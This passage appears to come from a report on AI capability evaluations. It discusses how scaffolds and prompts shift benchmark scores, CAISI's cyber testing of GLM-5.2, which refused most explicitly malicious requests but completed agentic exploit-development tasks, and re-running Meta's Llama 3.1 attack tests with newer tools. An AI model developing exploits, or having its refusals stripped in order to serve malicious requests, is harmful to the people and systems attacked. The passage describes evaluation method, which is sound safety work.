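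A shared scaffold can still suit some models less well than others, as the results for gpt-oss showed. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025, they trailed the best American models by the widest margin in software engineering and cyber tasks, where scores depend heavily on the scaffold.

A small change to a prompt can affect a model's scores. For the mathematics benchmarks in its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that told the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower. Mathematics questions need no tools, whereas an agent depends on many more choices of this kind, such as the format of its commands and how much of its history it keeps.

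Refusals had little effect on CAISI's cyber scores for GLM-5.2. The model refused most of the 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to develop an exploit as an agent. CAISI didn't test a version with its refusals removed, which might answer more of the malicious requests but couldn't improve on those ten tasks by refusing less.

Evaluators can still correct an inadequate release test of an open-weight model years later. Meta published the automated parts of its cyber tests, and users can still run the original Llama 3.1 weights. An evaluator could repeat the 85-run attack test or the exploit tests on the same model with Naptime's tools, VulnBot's planning or any newer scaffold. If the evaluator first reproduced Meta's 2024 scores in the original set-up, as Glazunov and Brand did for GPT-4 Turbo, the difference between the old and new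 scores would measure what Meta's tests had missed.
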